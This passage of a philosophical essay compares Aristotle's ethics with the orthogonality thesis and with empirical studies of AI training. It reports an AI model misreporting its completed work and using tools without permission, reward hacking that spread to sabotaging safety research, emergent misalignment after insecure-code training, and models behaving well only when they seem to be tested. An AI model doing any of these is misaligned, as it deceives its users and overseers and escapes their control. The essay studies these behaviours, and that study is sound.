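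Philosophers call premise 3, or something close to it, *internalism*. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* describes a strong version, on which anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has a reason or is motivated to do it. Dung grants this version for the sake of argument and still thinks that it gives us no protection. Suppose a professor of ethics writes excellent papers on why lying is wrong but feels no reluctance to lie. An internalist can accept that such people exist, but will say that the professor doesn't really judge that lying is wrong and uses the word "wrong" only to report what other people call wrong. In the same way, if a superintelligent machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, the internalist can tell us only that it didn't make a sincere moral judgement, which Dung calls "not comforting".

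So internalism makes premise 2 harder to defend. If moral knowledge requires the right motivation, a machine can acquire that knowledge by getting better at reasoning only if better reasoning also produces the motivation. If it requires no motivation, premise 3 is false. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) argues that an AI system could intend to act morally without any of the feelings or desires people associate with moral motivation. Even if such a system is possible, greater intelligence might not produce the intention.

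The premises are reasonably popular. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and the figure for internalism was about 41 per cent. But at most about 41 per cent could have accepted both, and Dung thinks realists are likelier than others to reject internalism. Häggström doubts that all the premises are true but thinks we should give that some probability, which lowers his estimate of the danger without ruling it out.

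### Whether Aristotle would grant the premises

Aristotle accepts that there is a truth about what is good for a human being. But he thinks the good differs between people and fish, so he has no reason to expect that this truth also determines what a machine should pursue. He would therefore grant the first premise for us, but probably not for the paperclip maker.

Aristotle would certainly reject the second. In the last chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics* (X.9, 1179b4–31), he says that arguments would rightly have earned large fees if they were enough to make people good. Arguments can encourage young people who already love what is noble. But a man who lives by his feelings won't listen to an argument against them, and won't understand it if he does. Habit has to prepare the listener first, as a farmer prepares the soil that will feed the seed. This fits Aristotle's view in Book VI that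 the true end appears only to a good person, however clever others may be.

Aristotle is close to the internalist on the third premise. In Book VII, chapter 3, he compares incontinent people, who say the right thing but act against it, with a drunk man reciting Empedocles and with beginners who string together the phrases of a science they don't yet know (1147a18–24). Beginners need time for the knowledge to become part of them. Practically wise people do act on what they know, but their knowledge comes with well-trained desires.

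Aristotle's account of why argument fails to change people may only partly apply to a machine, because he blames feelings for stopping people from listening, and a machine may not have any. But he also thinks that an argument for living well needs a listener who already cares about something it can appeal to. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would still lack such a concern, even if it listened calmly to the whole argument. Even Socrates, who expected far more from knowledge than Aristotle did, assumed that everyone wants to live well, and this AI would have no such desire.

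### Doing mathematics and being kind

All these arguments assume that an agent's goal is separate from its skill. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* rejects this separation for living things, arguing that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is plausible as a claim about where abilities come from, but an ability can outlast the need that shaped it. Someone who learned to follow tracks because he was hungry can use the same ability to hunt a fugitive.

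*After Orthogonality*, Grietzer's 2026 essay in The Gradient, proposes instead that rational people act within *practices*. A practice is a network of actions, dispositions to act, standards for judging actions, and resources. A practice is healthy if the actions that score well by its standards tend to lead to more such actions later.

Grietzer uses the mathematician Terence Tao's account of good mathematics as the main example. Tao lists many things mathematicians admire, including elegant proofs, strong theorems and clear exposition. But he says the best work is also part of a larger story that leads to good mathematics of many other kinds. Mathematicians can sense that a piece of work is "on to something" before they can say what. On Grietzer's account, they use one judgement to decide both what is excellent and what will be fruitful, rather than a list of what they want and a separate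 theory about how to get it. They improve that judgement by doing more mathematics.

Grietzer's formula for this kind of agency is "promote *x* *x*-ingly". A mathematician, for example, tries to bring about more good mathematics by doing good mathematics. If scientists wanted only to spread the truth, and didn't mind how, they might use propaganda, bribes and slander against colleagues they thought mistaken. Grietzer argues that science works because scientists mostly promote it scientifically, by submitting research for others to judge.

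The same formula applies to virtues, where it has a mathematical version. Suppose an agent values kindness. Let *k*(*a*) be how kind an action *a* is, and *K*(*a*) the total kindness we can expect from the agent later if it does *a*. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

*f*(*k*(*a*)) + *g*(*K*(*a*)),

where both *f* and *g* have upper limits and the limit on *g* is lower. For example, say that *f* runs from 0 to 10 and *g* from 0 to 2. A thoroughly cruel action gets 0 from *f*, so it can never total more than 2, however much kindness would follow from it. An ordinary kind action that gets 6 from *f* will always beat it. But the agent will accept a slightly less kind action now, worth 6 instead of 7, if this adds 2 from *g*. A machine that simply maximised the total amount of kindness would have no such protection against being cruel for a good cause.

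Grietzer claims that this form of agency is natural for AI systems as well as for people, because training strengthens whatever succeeds. If a kind action brings about more kindness, that success strengthens the habit of acting kindly. An agent that pursues an outcome by any means risks letting the means take over. Grietzer's example is a government that creates a secret police to protect democracy and increases its funding whenever it reports finding an agitator. The police may come to distort the government they were supposed to serve. An agent that promotes democracy democratically doesn't create this danger.

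Grietzer openly states that the claim holds only if there are usually kind actions that are also effective ways of promoting kindness. An engineering manager, for example, can learn many techniques that are both kind and effective, even if the most effective manager would be ruthless. If ruthlessness regularly outcompeted kindness in training, the argument would fail. Whether this happens is an empirical question that analysing the concept of a practice can't settle.

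Another open question is which practices an AI system would have. "Promote *x* *x*-ingly" describes a way of pursuing things, and *x* could be many things. Con artists have a craft with its own standards, and the best tricks attract apprentices who invent better ones. Grietzer concedes that some forms of "anti-excellence" can also spread themselves. A machine might also take part in a practice that we couldn't recognise, that had standards as demanding as those of mathematics, and that had no place for us.

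An AI might be unsafe even if it shares a practice with us. Grietzer asks whether an AI mathematician would count harvesting the Earth for computing power as part of doing mathematics, and thinks the prospects are good "but not simple". Human mathematicians do many things that aren't mathematics in order to do it, such as taking the bus to the office. Another example is an AI marriage counsellor on Mars that helps one couple tenderly but would destroy the Earth to help them better. Grietzer answers that kindness, honesty and respect are practices without a field of their own, and that they should govern how an agent does everything else.

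That answer describes a safe agent, but it doesn't show that an agent good at mathematics would become one. McDowell's argument that we can't separate a kind person's concern from what she sees doesn't show this either, because it is about people who are already kind. Bostrom could accept the idea of practices and still say that great skill is compatible with many different ones. Grietzer allows that we can write a practice down as a utility function, though an unnatural-looking one. Bostrom and Grietzer therefore disagree less about which agents could exist than about which ones training tends to produce.

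### Neither independent nor locked together

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* separates two claims that people easily confuse. One is that nearly all pairings of intelligence and motivation are possible. The other is that a highly intelligent system is about equally likely to have any motivation. Someone can accept the first and reject the second, which leaves room for views between Bostrom's and the moral realist's.

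The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposes the "obliqueness thesis", which holds that an agent's values tend to change as it becomes more intelligent, but different agents need not end up with the same values. She rejects both the strong form of orthogonality that Yudkowsky describes and "diagonality", the idea that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases.

One of Taylor's arguments is that a goal has to be about something, such as paperclips, and a more intelligent agent may come to understand the world in quite different terms. Suppose a machine learned what a paperclip was from photographs of offices, and can later design structures atom by atom. Its old concept may not settle whether a bent wire too small to hold paper counts as a paperclip, so by deciding, the machine partly changes what it wants. Taylor thinks nobody has found a satisfactory way to translate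 an old goal into a new picture of the world, and says she would change her mind if somebody did.

Wiggins described something similar in people, as when the loyal adviser worked out what would count as security for the widow. But the thief also made his aim more specific, and he still aimed to steal. If Taylor is right, a machine's goal will change as it learns, but the change might not bring the machine any closer to valuing people.

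Taylor's second argument is that a change in an agent's beliefs can be offset by a change in its values, so that it acts the same way. Suppose one woman thinks the chance of rain is 1 in 5. She values having an umbrella at 10 if it rains, and the nuisance of carrying it at −1 if it doesn't. She takes it because her expected gain is 0.2 × 10 = 2 and her expected loss is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. A second woman thinks the odds of rain are twice as high, which makes the chance 1 in 3, but she values the umbrella in the rain at only 5. Her expected gain is 1.67 and her expected loss is 0.67, both smaller than the first woman's by the same proportion, so she takes the umbrella too. If she values every outcome in the rain half as much as the first woman does, and every other outcome the same, the two will rank all their options identically.

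Taylor concludes that if intelligence changes an agent's beliefs, we shouldn't assume that its values stay separate from them. This argument is weaker, as she partly acknowledges. We may not be able to tell from outside which of the two women we are watching, but each might still have a definite belief about the rain. A designer could also keep a machine's goal in a separate part of its code. Taylor doubts that such a design would stay intact as it became more powerful, and her disagreement with Yudkowsky depends on this doubt.

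Häggström, following a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, describes the possibilities as paths through a space of goals. A machine's goal could come to rest almost anywhere if orthogonality is true, but in only one place if the whole Moral Realism Tall Order is true. There might also be a moderate number of resting places, in which case developers would have to find out which are good for us and start the machine on a path to one of them.

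### Installing wisdom

Chang's claim that wisdom "must be installed, not deduced" answers what he calls the *intelligence-completeness thesis*. The thesis is that a truly intelligent agent will consider the long term, the people its actions affect and the losses it can't undo, because these bear on its success at any goal, so wisdom is simply more intelligence. Chang admits that more capable systems handle such matters better on average. But he argues that as long as a system's objective stays fixed, more skill at pursuing that objective doesn't give the system the authority to question it.

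The intelligence-completeness thesis rests on a confusion between considering other people because they could interfere with one's plans and considering them for their own sake. The thieving adviser considers the widow's daughter very carefully because she might read the statements and discover the theft. If he became more intelligent, he would consider her even more carefully, but still only because she might expose him.

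Chang's conclusion needs another premise, though, because "installed" and "deduced" aren't the only possibilities. A system might pick up good values while learning from human deliberation, without anyone installing them as a separate layer. Chang accepts that a system could acquire wise-looking patterns of reasoning this way, but doubts that they would hold up in unfamiliar situations or under attack. He offers no experimental test of his proposal, so for now both it and his doubt rest on cases and argument.

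In X.9, Aristotle recommends laws because argument alone doesn't make people good. Most people, he says, obey necessity rather than argument, and law can compel them while also expressing a kind of practical wisdom (1180a4–22). Chang's layer could express its makers' wisdom in the same way, and Chang wants people to be able to revise it under legitimate authority. But Aristotle expects good laws to train citizens as well as restrain them, so that in time many will want to do what the law requires. A layer that blocks a coding agent from deleting tests won't have that effect unless its developers also use the blocked actions to train the agent.

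## What trained AI models show about ability and good ends

Aristotle hoped that good laws would give citizens good ends, and experiments can partly answer whether training can do the same for an AI system. Language models, the systems behind programs such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict text. Developers then train them further by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour. Researchers can measure a model's ability and conduct separately to see whether they improve together. They can also deliberately train a model badly and see what else changes.

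### Whether conduct improves with ability

Two OpenAI models from September 2026 give conflicting evidence about whether more able models behave better. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and The Next Web (2026) lists large gains in ability over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, including a rise from 22.4 to 64.6 per cent on a test of scientific work. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the new model also behaved better. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misconduct. In realistic tests of browsing and office work, it was less likely to lose data or make unauthorised transactions.

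Less than four weeks later, OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026) reports that the company had planned an October debut in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse than its predecessor in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) attributes the same two complaints to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

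Neither comparison isolates the effect of ability, because OpenAI also changes how it trains its models. It credits GPT-6 Astra's better conduct to improvements in everything from the text the model learned from to the way the company graded its behaviour. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, cite evidence that the more capable models now in use tend to agree more closely with people's moral intuitions. They attribute this to developers' safety work, and say that a capable model without such training doesn't show the same agreement. The orthogonality thesis allows for this correlation, since it is about which agents could exist.

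### Bad aims and plain mistakes

A model can behave badly without having a bad end. For example, a coding agent may report that it tested a program when it didn't, perhaps because it lost track during a long job, or because its training rewarded reports of success whether or not they were true. We can't identify the cause from one false report, but we might from a hundred. An agent that merely loses track should sometimes forget tests that it did run, so forgetfulness is a poor explanation if every error makes the work look better than it is.

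Acting without permission is a different sort of fault, because a model that uses an unauthorised tool to finish the user's task is still pursuing the user's goal. The model resembles the loyal adviser who invented a law to get the widow to sell her late husband's shares. Aquinas would call this craftiness.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure how consistent a model's errors are by giving it the same task many times. *Bias* is the distance between its average answer and the right one. *Variance* measures how widely its answers scatter around their own average. With squared errors,

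error = bias² + variance.

The share of a model's error that comes from variance is its *error-incoherence*. For example, suppose the widow ought to keep 24 months' expenses in cash. One program always recommends 18. Its squared error is 36, all from bias, so its incoherence is 0. Another recommends 18 half the time and 30 the other half. It has no bias because it is right on average, but its squared error is also 36, all from variance, so its incoherence is 1. A third recommends 15 or 27 equally often. Its average is 21, which is 3 too low, so its squared error is 9 from bias plus 36 from variance, and its incoherence is 36/45, or 0.8.

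The researchers tested several models from 2025, including Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, on science, general knowledge, safety questions and software repairs, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. The longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the more of its error came from variance. Harder questions take longer, but that doesn't fully explain the result. Even on the same question, a model's longer attempts were more incoherent than its shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

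In the Qwen3 family, larger models did better at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, although the latter trend was noisy. Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when variance falls. If bias² falls from 30 to 4 and variance from 10 to 6, the error drops from 40 to 10 while incoherence rises from 0.25 to 0.6.

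In a more artificial experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models of several sizes to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. In effect, the larger models learned what to aim for before they learned to reach it reliably. The researchers conclude that advanced systems doing complex work are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a bad goal consistently.

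Averaging several attempts reduces the variance in proportion to their number but doesn't change the bias. The widow's daughter could ask a program ten times how much cash her mother needs and average the answers, but she can't average out a mistake in selling the house, because she can sell it only once.

These results suggest that not every failure will look like the work of a paperclip machine. In Aristotle's terms, an agent whose long plans fail lacks cleverness, because it misses its target. But bias is only a rough sign of a bad end. A student who always forgets to convert miles into kilometres has a bias but no bad purpose. A bad end can also look inconsistent in these measurements. The software test records which parts of a program work after the model has repaired it, so a saboteur who broke a different part each time would add to the variance even though his aim never changed.

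Hägele and colleagues raise another doubt by dividing bias into two parts: the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what its training rewarded and what the developers wanted. Greater ability might shrink the first gap, and the variance too, without changing the second. Suppose developers want programs that work but reward an agent whenever the tests pass. A perfectly able agent would then make only the errors that the tests miss. The paper's tasks had clear right answers, so the researchers think the second gap was small. The results are therefore limited evidence about systems whose developers reward the wrong thing, which would most resemble a clever person with a bad target.

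### What people expect of an intelligent machine

Myers and Everett ran nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants to test whether people expect greater intelligence to come with greater morality. In the main studies, participants in Britain read about an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. Some read that experts had rated the character's intelligence as extremely high or very low. Others read that a breakthrough, in Tom's case a pill, had suddenly made the character more intelligent. In both designs, participants expected the more intelligent character to be more moral.

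They might have used "moral" to mean only that the character would know more about right and wrong. The later studies therefore separated moral competence, such as knowing moral norms and predicting harm, from moral motivation, such as wanting to help and to avoid harm. They also defined intelligence as the ability to achieve whatever goals one has, which is close to cleverness in Aristotle's sense. A sudden gain in this ability raised expectations of both competence and motivation, but of competence more. Expected motivation rose by about one standard deviation for OmegaAI and by about half as much for Tom.

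Aristotle remarked that people mistake cleverness for practical wisdom, and these participants may have done something similar. But they were describing what they expected an intelligent AI to be like, and may have drawn on their experience of products trained to behave well. Myers and Everett accept that such judgements may be roughly correct at present, though for the wrong reasons. The same judgements would mislead people about a powerful model released without safety training. Participants were also less complacent than their morality ratings suggest, since a gain in intelligence made OmegaAI seem more trustworthy but no less dangerous, and made Tom seem more dangerous.

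### Whether one kind of bad conduct spreads

Aristotle says that people become just or unjust by how they deal with others (1103b14–16). Something similar can happen to a language model. Training it on a narrow kind of bad conduct can make it behave badly in a broader range of situations than its trainers might expect, an effect called *emergent misalignment*.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of which later appeared in *Nature*, Betley and colleagues further trained models that already behaved well, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on about 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asks for help with a program, and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. The trained models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also produced malicious advice on unrelated subjects and claims that AI should enslave humans. GPT-4o gave such answers about 20 per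 cent of the time to eight questions the researchers had selected and about 6 per cent of the time to a wider set they had fixed in advance. Before the training, it had almost never done so.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up, notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and that training on secure code did not produce it. In a more revealing control, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a computer security class. Models trained on these examples did not turn malicious. Both groups of models had learned to write the same flawed code, so the code alone can't explain the difference. The examples differed in whether the assistant was hiding a danger from someone who trusted it or giving a teacher what she asked for.

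Aristotle makes a similar comparison in Book V (1130a24–28). One man commits adultery for profit and makes money by it, while another does it from appetite and loses money. Aristotle considers the first man unjust and the second self-indulgent. Both did the same thing, but what it shows about each man's character depends on what he did it for.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic found the same kind of spread without giving the model a set of harmful answers to copy. Their paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*, studies models that earn their reward without doing the work, for instance by making a program stop before any test can fail. The researchers trained a model on documents describing such tricks, then on real coding tasks in which the tricks worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also cooperated with imaginary criminals and tried to sabotage research on AI safety,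 though the training had rewarded neither. As in the control with the teacher, permission changed what the model learned from the same behaviour. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, it went on cheating, but most of the other misconduct disappeared.

This experiment also bears on Grietzer's argument in The Gradient that training can strengthen an agent's habit of promoting kindness kindly. That argument depends on good conduct being an effective way to succeed. In Anthropic's coding tasks, cheating was effective, so training strengthened it.

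Emergent misalignment resembles the effect Aristotle attributes to wickedness, which he says distorts our view of the starting points of action. Models trained to write careless code also began to make false statements about what is best, such as that humans should serve machines. But Aristotle doesn't think one vice brings the rest. He holds that practical wisdom brings all the virtues, so a coward can't be fully just, but it doesn't follow that a coward steals. In Book III he mentions men who are cowards in war and yet generous with money (1115a20–22). These models changed more than his theory would lead us to expect.

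The change is also easier to undo than vice, which Aristotle compares to a chronic disease. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2025 that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore a model's earlier conduct. Their paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, supports the explanation that bad training makes a model more likely to write as a villain would, which does not require its judgement to be corrupted. A language model learns from text by and about all sorts of people, and can continue a text in many voices. Someone who secretly puts security flaws into a client's program probably has bad intentions, so training on such examples makes a villain's voice more likely, even in answers to other questions. Inside GPT-4o, the researchers found a pattern of activity that was strongest on passages quoting morally dubious characters. It became stronger after the bad training, and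 the model behaved better when they suppressed it.

This explanation fits the control with the teacher, since a villain isn't the most likely person to help with her class. If it is right, bad conduct spreads in the model because writers who give a character one vice often give him others. We would then learn more from the experiments about how people imagine the wicked than about how wickedness affects judgement.

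*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead treats the effect as an erosion of the model's earlier safety training. Erosion may be part of it, but a model that had simply lost its safety training should readily carry out harmful requests, and the models in the original experiment still refused most of them. These refusals also count slightly against the other explanation, because we might expect a villain to help.

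The model may have become bad, or it may only have taken on a bad character. An actor who plays Iago still has a character of his own, but it isn't clear that a language model has one. Someone who lets the model manage her savings may lose them in either case. The difference matters for the comparison with Aristotle, though, because he thinks pleasure and pain distort people's judgement, and we have no reason to think that the model enjoyed writing insecure code. The experiments support the more limited claim that, in a system that learned from human writing, developers can't assume bad conduct in one kind of task won't spread to others.

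### Just acts and just people

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, gives the possibility of such spread as a reason for preferring judgement to rules. If developers trained Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this isn't in the person's interest, Claude might learn the broader lesson that it is the kind of entity that protects itself before it helps anybody. Anthropic also says it is less interested in Claude's ethical theorising than in whether Claude knows how to act well in a particular situation, and it hopes Claude can weigh many considerations quickly and sensibly. Aristotle similarly preferred the person who knows that chicken is wholesome to the one who knows only the theory.

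But Anthropic doesn't rely on Claude's judgement alone. The constitution absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping anyone make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. It also asks Claude, for now, to prioritise supporting human oversight of AI over its wider ethical judgement. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect and may have given Claude mistaken values without Claude knowing. Aristotle would find this reason plausible, since he says that bad people don't know what is wrong with them. A fully wise agent might not need the precaution, but nobody can yet show that a given model is fully wise.

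The difficulty goes back to a puzzle in Book II, chapter 4 (1105a17–b12). Aristotle says that we become just by doing just things, which raises the question of whether anyone who does just things must already be just. He answers that a person can do a just act without doing it as a just person would. To act as a just person does, she must know what she is doing, decide to do it for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchanging state. He compares someone who writes a grammatical sentence by luck or at another person's prompting, without knowing grammar.

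Habituation is supposed to take a learner from the first kind of act to the second. Training a model resembles habituation in some ways: the learner does the right thing before it has the settled disposition to do so, and other people's approval and correction shape what it does next. The apprentice adviser went through statements with her clients because her employer made her, and a model gives honest answers because its trainers reward them.

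Yet the reward is a number that the training software uses to adjust the model's internal settings, not a treat that the model enjoys. The apprentice came to like explaining things to worried clients, and on Moss's reading this pleasure made honest dealing look good to her. Aristotle even uses pleasure as a test of character (1104b3–8). A man who gladly turns down a third helping is temperate, while one who resents turning it down is still self-indulgent. Developers can't apply this test to a model, because they don't know whether it enjoys anything.

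Researchers can more easily test for a firm state, by checking whether a model's good conduct survives unfamiliar situations and pressure from users. In emergent misalignment, further training on a few thousand examples can undo that conduct. This need not mean that no model has a firm state, because further training alters the model itself, which makes it more like a brain injury than like temptation. If a man begins to lie after a brain injury, we don't usually conclude that he was never honest.

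The second condition is the hardest to test. The frightened adviser protects the widow's savings only because auditors inspect his accounts, and a model might likewise behave well only when it seems to be being tested. OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested limits what its own alignment results show. Training can make this problem worse, because penalising a model for every lie developers catch discourages lying but leaves undetected lies unpunished. *Alignment ideas inspired by human virtue development*, a speculative forum post, compares this to punishment that only teaches children to lie better. It suggests looking for an AI equivalent of research on how children come to hold values as their own.

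Even a model that behaved well everywhere, observed or not, might fall short of Aristotle's standard. It might be closer to a well-trained child who reliably shares her sweets without knowing why sharing is good than to a con artist, whose good behaviour serves some other aim. Asking the model for its reasons won't settle whether it meets the standard. Anthropic says in Claude's constitution that it doesn't treat Claude's endorsement of the document as strong evidence that the document is right, because Claude was trained on it. Aristotle also criticised people who discuss virtue instead of practising it, comparing them to patients who listen carefully to their doctor but don't follow the advice (1105b12–18).

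### Virtues as a target for training

Even if developers can check only for good conduct, they still have to decide what kind of conduct to train. *Aligning to Virtues* compares virtues with three other training targets. An AI that aims only at certain outcomes has a reason to seek the power to bring them about. Fixed rules will be too strict in some situations and too loose in others. An AI that simply obeys its user will harm other people if told to.

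The essay's best example is honesty. An adviser can obey the rule against lying and still let the widow believe that her shares are safe, as long as he never says so. An honest adviser would notice her mistake and correct it. The essay also suggests that virtues resist clever arguments better, because someone who cares only about results can easily talk himself into a white lie. This is plausible for people, but for a model it depends on whether training has produced honesty or only a habit of sounding honest.

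In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) have a related aim, which is for AI to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. Their group includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

In the discussion below *Aligning to Virtues*, one reader asked whom a kind AI should be kind to, and what a dutiful one should be dutiful towards, since people have done terrible things out of duty. Another objected that people agree on the names of the virtues but disagree enormously about how to apply them. Aristotle would expect this disagreement, because he doesn't think anyone can work out from the word "generous" how much to give, or to whom. He leaves that to practical wisdom. But AI developers can't appeal to practical wisdom in the same way while they are still trying to produce it. They have to choose examples of kindness to train on, using their own judgement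 about what counts.

The reader who pointed out this disagreement also asked whether anyone would want an aviation regulator that was unshakeably honest and fair but didn't think hard about consequences. Aristotle wouldn't, because he thinks practical wisdom requires cleverness, so the objection works only against a kind of virtue that doesn't include deliberation.

The most radical objection was that nobody can install a virtue in someone else. On this view, an agent has to choose its virtues for itself, so an AI with real integrity would resist the attempt, and in any other AI the result would mean nothing. Aristotle does require a good person to choose good acts for their own sake, but not to have chosen the upbringing that made her able to. He says the habits we form from childhood make all the difference (1103b23–25), and children don't choose those habits, so if outside training ruled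 out virtue, no human being would have any.
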